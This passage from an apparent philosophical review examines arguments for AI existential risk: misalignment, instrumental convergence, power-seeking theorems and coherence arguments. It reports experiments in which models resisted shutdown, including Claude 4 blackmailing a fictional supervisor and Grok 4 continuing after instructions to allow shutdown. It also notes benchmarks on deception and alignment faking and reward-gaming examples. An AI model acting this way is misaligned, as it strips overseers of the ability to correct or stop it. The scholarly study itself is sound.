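Thorstad finds the most common informal support for the third claim in Carlsmith, Dung and others, and calls it the argument from misalignment:

1. Humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned artificial agents.
2. Misaligned agents would be likely to pursue several values so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.
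3. Therefore, a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to do so.

The argument depends heavily on how badly misaligned the agents are. On the usual definitions, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. If misalignment can be that mild, the first premise is easy to accept, but we have no reason to believe the second. The second becomes plausible only with a stronger sense of "misaligned", and Thorstad suggests two. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent minds some kinds of human disempowerment much less than it should. In rapid swamping, an agent values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowering us. But on either reading, the first premise lacks support. Müller and Cannon made a similar complaint about "intelligence".

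To illustrate swamping with made-up numbers, suppose a system gives each cup of green tea a value of 1 and the disempowerment of humanity a value of minus one trillion. If seizing power would add more than a trillion cups, and every cup counts equally, the system prefers to seize power. If the total value of extra cups levels off at half a trillion, it never does. So even a slightly excessive enthusiasm for tea could be dangerous in a system with vast resources, provided that it always values more tea. The example sounds harmless because most of us imagine someone who eventually has enough tea.

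One reason to expect severe misalignment is that developers often reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that, to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Another reason is that a goal that works in training may fail elsewhere. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and in a world with plenty of them it collected keys and ignored the chests. An agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful caused deforestation in other settings. Finally, developers may not notice bad goals, because complex systems are hard to interpret and a system with such goals may have an incentive to hide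 them.

Thorstad accepts that all of this will happen to some degree. But he notes that many of the examples involve very simple systems, and says none comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires. He expects errors like the one about keys to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He also thinks a superintelligence wouldn't need its goals stated as a crude instruction, because language models already understand a good deal of morality. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons.

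This exchange is weak evidence, even as an illustration, because it shows only that a model can recognise an atrocity when someone describes one and asks for its opinion. The worry is about what a system does in the middle of a task when nobody has raised the subject. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o about hoarding keys, and it replied that this would be counterproductive because the game gives points for opened chests. But a model can know what a game rewards without wanting it, and Dung made the same point about ethics.

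*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) also describes some of the evidence on the other side. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Presumably it could also have explained why blackmail is wrong. So moral understanding doesn't reliably keep a model from using harmful means, which weakens one of Thorstad's main grounds for optimism. The test supports Goal Pursuit for at least one system in one situation. It falls far short of the catastrophic version, since the model threatened only one fictional man, with information the researchers had supplied.

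### Whether the danger lies in the plans

Some defenders reply that their argument needs no assumption about what AI systems value. Suppose we want a system to do something extraordinarily hard, such as working out how to run a human mind on a computer. Many plans would succeed, but defenders expect most of them to involve gathering enormous resources and removing whatever might interfere, including people. If so, a plan picked at random from the successful ones would probably kill us because of the nature of the task and the world.

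Bostrom's thesis is about most goals, whereas this claim is about most plans for achieving a single difficult goal. This claim could therefore be true even if few goals required much power, as long as people gave AI systems very hard tasks.

However, "picked at random" is already an assumption about the machine. The world determines which plans would work and how much harder the safe ones are to find, but not which plan a system chooses. A system that rejects every plan it expects to hurt people will carry out a safe one if it finds one, and otherwise it will fail. If safe plans are rare, it will have to search much longer or fail more often, and whether a system accepts that depends on how it makes decisions. The danger comes from the task alone only if no safe plan exists.

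Defenders can answer that counting possibilities often predicts well. Hardly any orderings of a pack put all the red cards first, so we can be confident that a shuffled pack won't either, even if we know nothing about the shuffler. But the prediction fails if the shuffler is a conjuror who wants the red cards on top. So the view about plans needs the premise that training for success produces systems whose choice of plan depends almost as little on whether humans survive as the result of a fair shuffle depends on the cards' colour. This premise looks like a crux. Someone who thinks developers will select hard for results and only weakly for restraint has reason to accept it, but Thorstad, who expects capable systems to weigh moral considerations as they choose, would not.

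### What it means to promote a goal

Goal Realization seems to be the safe part of the thesis, since resources plainly help with most things. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that even this part hides a premise. On a widely accepted view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. A person who wants to stay dry has a reason to open an umbrella in the rain, unless it is full of holes. Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument on this basis:

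1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources if, and only if, doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Almost whatever its goals are, acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes them.
3. Therefore, almost whatever its goals are, it has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of resources.

Bostrom writes about increasing "the chances" that an agent achieves its goal, so promoting a goal presumably means making its achievement more likely. The difficulty is to say more likely than what. One suggestion is to compare the probability after the action with the probability just before it. Sharadin tests this on Artie, an academic who wants tenure. Artie will probably publish regularly (88%), which would give him a 95% chance of tenure. He may publish sporadically (10%), with a 75% chance, or never (2%), with a 0.1% chance. His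 overall chance beforehand is

0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.91

If he then publishes sporadically, his chance falls from 91% to 75%. On this account he has worked against his own goal, even though publishing sporadically is far better for him than never publishing. Comparing an action with doing nothing, or with whatever the agent would otherwise have done, causes similar problems in other cases.

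Sharadin's solution is to always name the alternative. Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. The second premise of Bostrom's argument is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the agent would do instead of acquiring extreme resources. If the alternative is acquiring nothing, the premise is very plausible but not frightening. Similarly, Brett will achieve almost any goal better by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison, but that is no reason to avoid him unless those are his only options. If the alternative is acquiring a moderate amount of resources, the conclusion would be frightening, but the premise is false for many goals. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

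One could object that the million helps a little, in case a thief takes the first dollar or the shop has just raised its prices. If any increase in probability counts, however tiny, the premise survives for most goals. But then the reason it supplies is also tiny, and an agent with any competing aim could ignore it. Sharadin himself thinks that dangerous reasons of this kind, if they exist, are probably very weak. (He also argues that the main rival account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better, doesn't rescue Bostrom's argument.)

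To be alarming, the argument therefore needs a premise about what goals advanced AI systems will have, namely goals for which extreme resources are much better than moderate ones. Calculating as many decimals of pi as possible is such a goal. Making as much money as possible is a more realistic example, and companies may well want systems that do that. The premise may be true, but Bostrom wanted an argument that would work without knowing what the goals were. Sharadin sees no reason to think that a large proportion of a superintelligence's possible goals are of this kind.

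### Whether a rational agent keeps its goals

Another of Bostrom's convergent aims is goal preservation, which Häggström's paperclip maker practises because a change of goal would normally mean fewer paperclips.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to keep their goals. They understand instrumental rationality as taking suitable means to the goals one has. Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. They argue that she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had, because there was no cake to refuse on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

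An obvious objection is that she went wrong on Monday. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic adapted another of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and leave the wall unfinished. If she doesn't press it, she is knowingly omitting a step that her present goal requires. The three philosophers had anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will lack the means you need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time the failure occurs, the person no longer has the goal.

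The critic answered that someone is instrumentally irrational when they fail to take the necessary means to a goal they still have, not when they fail to achieve it, and that Marian fails to take those means on the first day. This seems right for goals about how the world should be. If Marian wants the wall to be blue, her goal is still unmet when the wall is half white, even if she has stopped caring.

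Another participant expressed the disagreement as two ways of scoring the future. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, *V*₀ the agent's present values, and *V*ₜ its values at time *t*. An agent that maximises the sum of *V*₀(*s*ₜ) over all future times judges the whole future by its present values, so it will usually protect them. An agent that maximises the sum of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ) judges each moment by the values it will have then. It won't protect its present goals, and it has an incentive to give itself new ones that are very easy to satisfy. The claim that an agent will preserve its goals therefore depends on the premise that it judges the future by its present values.

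Southan, who took part in the discussion, made a narrow claim. He granted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he did not predict that AI systems would abandon theirs. He also found it plausible that AI systems will protect their values for other reasons, such as that people roughly do so and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. But those reasons depend on a superintelligence resembling minds we know, an assumption Bostrom's thesis avoids. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* offers Bostrom some support without that assumption. Using decision theory, Gallow finds a bias towards preserving one's desires even in agents whose desires are random.

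Settling this dispute would probably not change many estimates of the risk, because a system can do great damage before its goals change, and the new goals may be no safer.

### What the shutdown argument must add

Survival is especially important among the convergent aims because it bears on a natural objection, that people could simply switch off a system that misbehaves. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out the usual answer in three steps. First, for a wide range of goals and situations, an agent would be more likely to achieve its goal if it preserved itself. Second, agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation. Third, they are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

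Thorstad identifies two additions the argument needs. Its first step considers one goal at a time, so it needs premises about the whole set of an agent's goals and how the agent balances them. Its conclusion is also too general. To support a claim about existential risk, it must show that agents would avoid shutdown even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe would set back many goals, so an agent's reason to survive in ordinary situations may not apply in that case. Closing this gap requires assuming that the agents place no final value on things like human welfare, or that their other goals can often outweigh the catastrophe.

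Thorstad calls these premises strong. They look less strong if we consider only the systems the argument is about, those about to cause a catastrophe. Such a system is either making a mistake, in which case it has good reason to let people stop it once it finds out, or willing to accept the result. If it is willing, it evidently gives human welfare too little weight to be restrained by it, which is close to what the added premise says. This defence explains why such systems would be hard to stop, but it assumes that they will exist without giving a reason to expect them.

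Thorstad also examines experimental evidence from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown and answered more problems 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the current task, and 2% of the time when told that it took priority over all other instructions.

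The high initial figures don't surprise Thorstad, because the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He adds that nothing harmful was at stake, that this is one study of one task, and that the resistance persisted mainly in one of the thirteen models. He also cites a test of three models by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in which the resistance disappeared once the instructions explained that the models could comply by requesting the next problem as usual. It also disappeared when the instructions gave the reason for the shutdown, which was that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. That result is hard to reconcile with self-preservation, because a system trying to survive should have resisted more when given that reason. Confusion about which instruction took priority fits the results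 better. Grok 4 is still a concern, because it usually kept going after a plain request to allow shutdown.

### A test across the training of one model

These experiments observe finished models. The step from usefulness to pursuit also suggests that optimising a system harder for an objective during training will make it more inclined to preserve itself, acquire resources and deceive. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a language model with released versions from successive stages of training. The model learns first from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from comparisons between better and worse answers (preference training). In the third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding,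 and rewards the correct ones.

The three researchers gave the same 76 tasks to sixteen versions of the model. Two came from the ends of the first two stages, thirteen came from partway through reinforcement learning, and one was the final release. The tasks came from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that covers evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for the relevant kind of reasoning, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the answers again as a check. The table shows seven of the sixteen versions.

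| Version | Answers GPT-4o flagged | 95% confidence interval | Agreement between the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| RLVR, step 600 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% | 69.7% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
| RLVR, step 1050 | 18.4% | 10.5–27.6% | 80.3% |
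| Final release | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

The rate rose through preference training and early reinforcement learning, then fell to less than half its starting level. Between the fine-tuned version and the final release, thirteen tasks stopped producing flagged answers and three started. The p-values for this drop range from 0.009 to 0.03, so it is unlikely to be chance. The rate for a larger model in the same family, with 32 billion parameters, fell from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the researchers tested only its fine-tuned and final versions. The wording of the tasks, such as whether they used a harmful tone or presented humans as obstacles, accounted for only about 15% of the variation in scores.

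Alparslan and colleagues describe the agreement between the judges as moderate and advise caution about the absolute rates. The problem may be more serious, because Gemini may have flagged hardly any answers at any stage. If so, the share of answers GPT-4o flagged and the share on which the judges agreed would add up to almost exactly 100%, as they do in every row of the table. The average difference between the two judges' scores also fits this explanation, since it equals GPT-4o's own average score for both the fine-tuned and the final version. If Gemini scored nearly every answer zero, the rise and fall depend on GPT-4o's judgement alone.

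Taken at face value, the results count against the idea that optimising for any objective steadily brings out instrumental aims. They count much less against a careful version of the thesis. As the paper notes, rewarding correct maths or code gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources, preserve itself or deceive anyone, so Goal Realization barely applies to the training. A model can also give a flagged answer without pursuing an instrumental aim. One task asks a model that is organising a climate conference how it would handle influential sceptics who plan to attend, and invites it to include steps that humans might not immediately notice. A more informative experiment would train a model on tasks where gaining resources or avoiding interruption increases the reward, then test whether it still does these things on tasks where they don't.

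## What the mathematical results on power-seeking assume

Proving a claim requires stating its assumptions, so formal versions of the instrumental convergence thesis are a good place to look for premises that informal versions leave out. Researchers have published several "power-seeking theorems" since 2015, and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines what they imply about existential risk. Most of the later theorems build on a result about reinforcement learning that Turner, Smith and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

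### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions an agent can take in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each other state. At every step the agent receives a reward that depends on its current state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and a γ close to 1 describes a patient agent. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed and vary the reward function, which represents the agent's goal.

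They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it at a state *s*, they average over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward an optimal agent would collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for starting in *s*, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents.

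Imagine a cleaning robot that can either shut down for good or stay on. If it stays on, it settles permanently in the kitchen or the hall. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so only its final state matters. Each of the three final states has a reward picked at random between 0 and 1. A robot that has shut down gets 1/2 on average. A robot that can still choose between the kitchen and the hall gets the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average. So the robot has more power if it stays on.

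These figures depend on how we pick the rewards. If we were sure that the robot's only reward was for being off, the shutdown state would have the most power. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to do this:

| Reward for shutdown | Reward for kitchen | Reward for hall | Best choice |
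|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six, and the same is true for any three different numbers. With a thousand rooms to settle in, it would be best in 1,000 cases out of 1,001. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour staying on. Strictly, the theorem is that among the permutations of any reward function, at least as many favour the option with more final states as favour the other. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while escaping leaves thousands of endings possible. Most reward functions therefore favour escaping, even though very few of them resemble the game's own score.

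The count holds because swapping the rewards of two states swaps the robot's choice between them. It doesn't depend on the robot being good at getting reward. A robot that always chose the state with the lowest reward would also stay on in four of the six cases. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the result to a range of decision-makers, from optimal to random.

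The option that gives more power can also be the worse choice for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one route leads to any of three final states and another leads to only two of those three. The first route has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of randomly picked reward functions. For the rest, the best final state is one of the two that both routes reach, and the more powerful route takes longer to get there.

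### What the count leaves out

An optimal policy is a strange model of a trained system. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so an agent that always followed the optimal policy would have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues give this example, and caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks give the agent only partial information. On his website, turntrout, Turner now calls the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about alignment. He recommends the later paper with Tadepalli for explaining the concern to other machine learning researchers, because it has a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes.

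The theorem also treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In the version of the paper copied in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, a footnote states this assumption and adds that it is sometimes false. The assumption is roughly true of a chess program that gets a reward only for winning, but it was false of the agent that came to value keys. One could keep the mathematics and read "reward" as whatever the trained agent wants, but then the table shows only how many possible goals favour staying on. To predict what an agent will do, we also need to know which of those goals training is likely to produce.

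Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others. Thorstad thinks this makes the count much less interesting. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he supposes that he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have ended up with those values. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, the great majority of permutations favour a crime, but he is hardly more likely to commit one. Likewise, he thinks a superintelligence would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, even with imperfect training data and an imperfect capacity for moral learning.

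The paper by Turner and colleagues contains the beginning of a reply. They agree that designers try to specify good rewards, but say it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. To see what this disagreement does to the conclusion, let *t* be the probability that training gives the robot goals that favour shutdown whenever its operators want it. Suppose that otherwise its goals are as good as random, and that it has *n* alternatives to shutdown. The chance that it prefers to stay on is then

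(1 − *t*) × *n*/(*n* + 1)

If *t* is 99%, this comes to 0.7% with two alternatives and 1% with a thousand. If *t* is 50%, it is about 50% with a thousand. The theorem is about the second factor, which is already close to 1 for any system with many alternatives. It is not about *t*, which is what the two sides disagree on.

The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. If we split shutdown into "off in the kitchen" and "off in the hall", there are four final states instead of three, and staying on is best in only half of the permutations. Thorstad illustrates this with Dreamland, a place that an agent can enter but never leave. Once there, it moves freely among many harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If we replace the robot's shutdown state with 98 of these, then by the same count, going to Dreamland is best in 98% of permutations.

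If we accept this result, we can easily remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. A more natural reply, with which Thorstad has a good deal of sympathy, is that a sophisticated agent would regard all this sheep-counting as much the same as being switched off. But anyone who gives that reply has admitted that agents don't value states as if any reward were equally likely to belong to any state, and the original count relied on the assumption that they do. So the argument needs a premise about which differences between states the agent will care about.

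The theorem also doesn't address the degree of power. The robot's world contains no humans, and nobody is harmed if the robot settles in the hall. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they don't prove this, and they say nobody yet understands formally when seeking power disempowers others. Thorstad argues that the theorem supports the wrong part of the case for existential risk. It helps answer the objection that we could switch off an AI system that was trying to disempower us, but it gives no reason to think a system would try, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would also do better with more power in this sense.

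### Desires picked at random

Gallow starts by granting Bostrom much of his argument. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and supposes that unless somebody carefully designs her desires, we should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires. Then he asks what she would probably do.

The agent's desires assign a number to each way the world might turn out, and she chooses the act with the highest expected value. Calling her desires "random" means that the number has the same average for every world, that it is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it, and that learning how much she likes some worlds gives us no information about how much she likes the others.

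Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, Sia, whose desires are random, is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, whatever the acts are. There is therefore no convergence in such choices. Probabilities add up to one, so an act that makes some worlds more likely must make others less likely, and random desires are equally likely to favour either group. Money helps both the person who wants gum and the person who wants a yacht only because each decides later what to buy, so it is not a counterexample to a result about one-off choices.

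When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, she is slightly more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Gallow's proof of this assumes that the random numbers follow the same bell curve for every world. The value of a gamble is an average of several of these numbers, and averages tend to be closer to the middle. Similarly, one die shows a six in one throw out of six, but two dice average six in only one throw out of thirty-six. If an act gives the worlds probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the spread of its possible values is proportional to √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …). That is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for an even chance of four outcomes. Acts with a wider spread are more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia's probabilities of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He doubts that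 this bias has much to do with gaining resources or intelligence, because Sia would find it hard to predict the results of improving her own mind.

The effect is larger when Sia has later choices to make. Suppose she sees a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes and she can see them all by waiting, the first has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she is 90% likely to wait. Gallow derives her bias towards preserving her desires in much the same way. Suppose she will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and will choose *a* if she changes her desires now. Changing them leads to one world, while keeping them lets her pick the better of two others. If her feelings about the three worlds follow the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three, by the same arithmetic as in the example of the robot staying switched on.

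Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. A preference for having more choices can even work against survival. He imagines that Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. All but one of her possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so she will probably pull it. It also isn't clear that killing off humanity would give her more choices. Humans might threaten her, but other agents also tend to create decisions that she would otherwise never face.

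He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither. The warning is fair, although it matters less when the stakes are this high.

The randomness assumption in Gallow's model represents our ignorance, but it also removes most of what we ordinarily mean by having a goal, and it weakens convergence for that reason. Suppose the robot would have a better chance of getting the kitchen clean if it first fetched a key. A robot that cares only about the kitchen will fetch the key. In Gallow's model, "clean kitchen, fetched the key" and "clean kitchen, didn't fetch it" are two different worlds, and the robot's liking for one is unrelated to its liking for the other, so it may well leave the key alone. Gallow defends treating such worlds as different. If Sia wants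 to calculate the digits of pi, he says, we shouldn't assume away the possibility that she would rather not interrupt her calculations to turn us into raw material. But we could leave that possibility open by letting her care somewhat about how she reaches a result, without making her preferences about the two worlds completely unrelated.

### How much power predicts

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, defends part of the thesis. His agents also have random goals, but they value only final outcomes, and several routes can lead to the same outcome. He requires only that every permutation of an agent's values is equally likely, that no pattern of values is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The values an agent assigns to different outcomes don't have to be independent.

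He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose an agent chooses between two positions, one of which ranks higher for power. Convergence is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher one as the lower one, strict if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolute if it is certain to.

Whether convergence is strict or absolute depends on what "more power" means. Tarsney treats an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, convergence is strict but not absolute, because an agent may have no use for the extra lotteries. Convergence is absolute if the better position lets the agent start from any lottery available in the worse one and shift at least a little probability from any outcome to any other.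 An agent would even accept a small risk of something it disliked to get into such a position. A large supply of money or computing power might come close to providing one.

A choice that leaves more options open is not always one that a random agent is more likely to make. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries, both of which make outcome 2 more likely than outcome 1 and leave outcome 3 at 1/6. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up and one with the opposite preference goes down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

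Tarsney finds more reason for an agent to survive than Gallow does. A dead agent has no further influence, so death leaves it only one lottery over outcomes. If the agent could get the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival offers everything that death does and usually more. Tarsney admits that this is somewhat idealised. For example, an idle robot still uses electricity and takes up space, so staying on may not reproduce exactly what would have happened without it.

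He also proves that no ranking of all positions by power could predict what random agents will tend to choose in every case. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two kinds of influence. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leave the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster should rule out the disaster, which gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that cares about only one outcome should make that outcome more likely, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. Neither option gives both agents more power than the other option does. To predict the choice, we have to know whether agents are easy or hard to please, which is information about their goals.

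Absolute power is an exception, because either of these agents could fully satisfy its preferences if it could bring about any outcome with certainty. Every agent in the model therefore ranks absolute power at least as high as any other position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. So Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict much more about AI systems that have a good chance of near-absolute power than about systems in a world like ours, where even the strongest actors have rivals and seeking power means taking risks and giving up other things.

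One person can have absolute power without anyone else having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all happen to want the same toppings, and who would each give way if anyone suggested something else. Each of them has absolute power over the order. When people want different things and won't defer, one person's gain in power is at least partly another's loss. The argument that AI will disempower humans therefore also needs the premise that AI systems and humans will want different things and won't defer to each other.

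### One robot in three models

All three models give the same result for the cleaning robot. Shutdown leads to one final state and staying on leads to a choice of two others, so the robot stays on with probability 2/3 (in Gallow's model, provided that the three desires follow the same distribution). All three also assume that the agent ranks everything on a single scale and maximises it, which requires, among other things, that it can compare any two outcomes (the completeness axiom). The authors agree on the mathematics but differ about which decisions and goals a model should contain, and most of these differences become questions about real AI systems.

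Gallow and Tarsney reach different verdicts on survival because they look at different decisions. In the roulette game, the safe option rules out every later choice. In Tarsney's case, an agent that stays alive can still reach the outcomes its death would have led to. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face, so his results don't show which case is typical. Tarsney's is probably closer to an ordinary shutdown, since a system that stays on can usually choose among many actions afterwards, including doing very little.

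Tarsney's and Gallow's models also make different assumptions about whether an agent cares how it reaches an outcome. If a coding system wants its tests to pass and doesn't care how, Tarsney's model fits it better than Gallow's. Neither model fits very well if the system strongly dislikes gaining power. Tarsney accepts that convergence could never be absolute if agents might have dislikes of this kind. He suggests that the weaker forms of convergence could still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it.

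People who train AI systems know something about the systems' goals. Neither Gallow nor Tarsney claims that real systems will have random goals, and Tarsney says it is unclear whether alignment will be hard. Thorstad adds the premise that training will reliably give capable systems enough moral sense that they would rather be switched off than disempower humanity. Experiments can test part of this premise. The shutdown tests on Grok 4 and other models are an early attempt, and Grok 4's results count somewhat against it.

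People disagree over Tarsney's condition about near-absolute power in the same way they disagree over Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment. Near-absolute power is attainable if Soares is right about how far ahead one system could get. But if Aschenbrenner is right about competition, Tarsney's result predicts little, and Aschenbrenner could accept every theorem in this literature without raising his estimate of the risk.

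## Whether consistent choice requires maximising one utility function

The models of Turner, Gallow and Tarsney all assume an agent that ranks everything on a single scale and maximises it. Many writers on AI risk expect capable systems to fit this description because of the coherence argument. According to this argument, any other agent is liable to make a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards, and a sufficiently capable agent won't do this.

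A utility function gives each outcome a number. An option's expected utility is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an agent gives an apple 10, a pear 6 and nothing 0, a 50% chance of an apple has an expected utility of 5, so the agent should prefer a pear. An agent counts as maximising expected utility if it chooses as though it did this calculation, even if it doesn't.

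John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent counts as an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
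- Continuity: if it ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The usual defence of such axioms is a money pump, a series of trades that takes money from an agent whose preferences break them. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each trade it prefers. If it starts with an apple, it will pay to swap it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, losing three pence and ending up with the same fruit.

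The philosopher Elliott Thornley wrote the coherence argument out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). In slightly different words it runs:

1. There are theorems showing that any agent that doesn't count as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. (A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.)
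2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, they will count as expected utility maximisers.

Writers usually go on to infer that such agents will seek resources and resist shutdown.

### The axiom that went missing

Thornley objects that the first premise is false. He went through the theorems that people had cited for it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes which preferences a maximiser has but doesn't concern losing out. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they show only that someone whose credences break the laws of probability will accept bets that are bound to lose money, and they put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

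Thornley thinks the mistake probably started with a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, which tried to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities but overlooked the completeness axiom. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four of the theorem's axioms, but those for the other three assume completeness, so the whole case depends on the money pump for completeness. Gustafsson was also arguing about what rationality requires, not about what an AI system will do.

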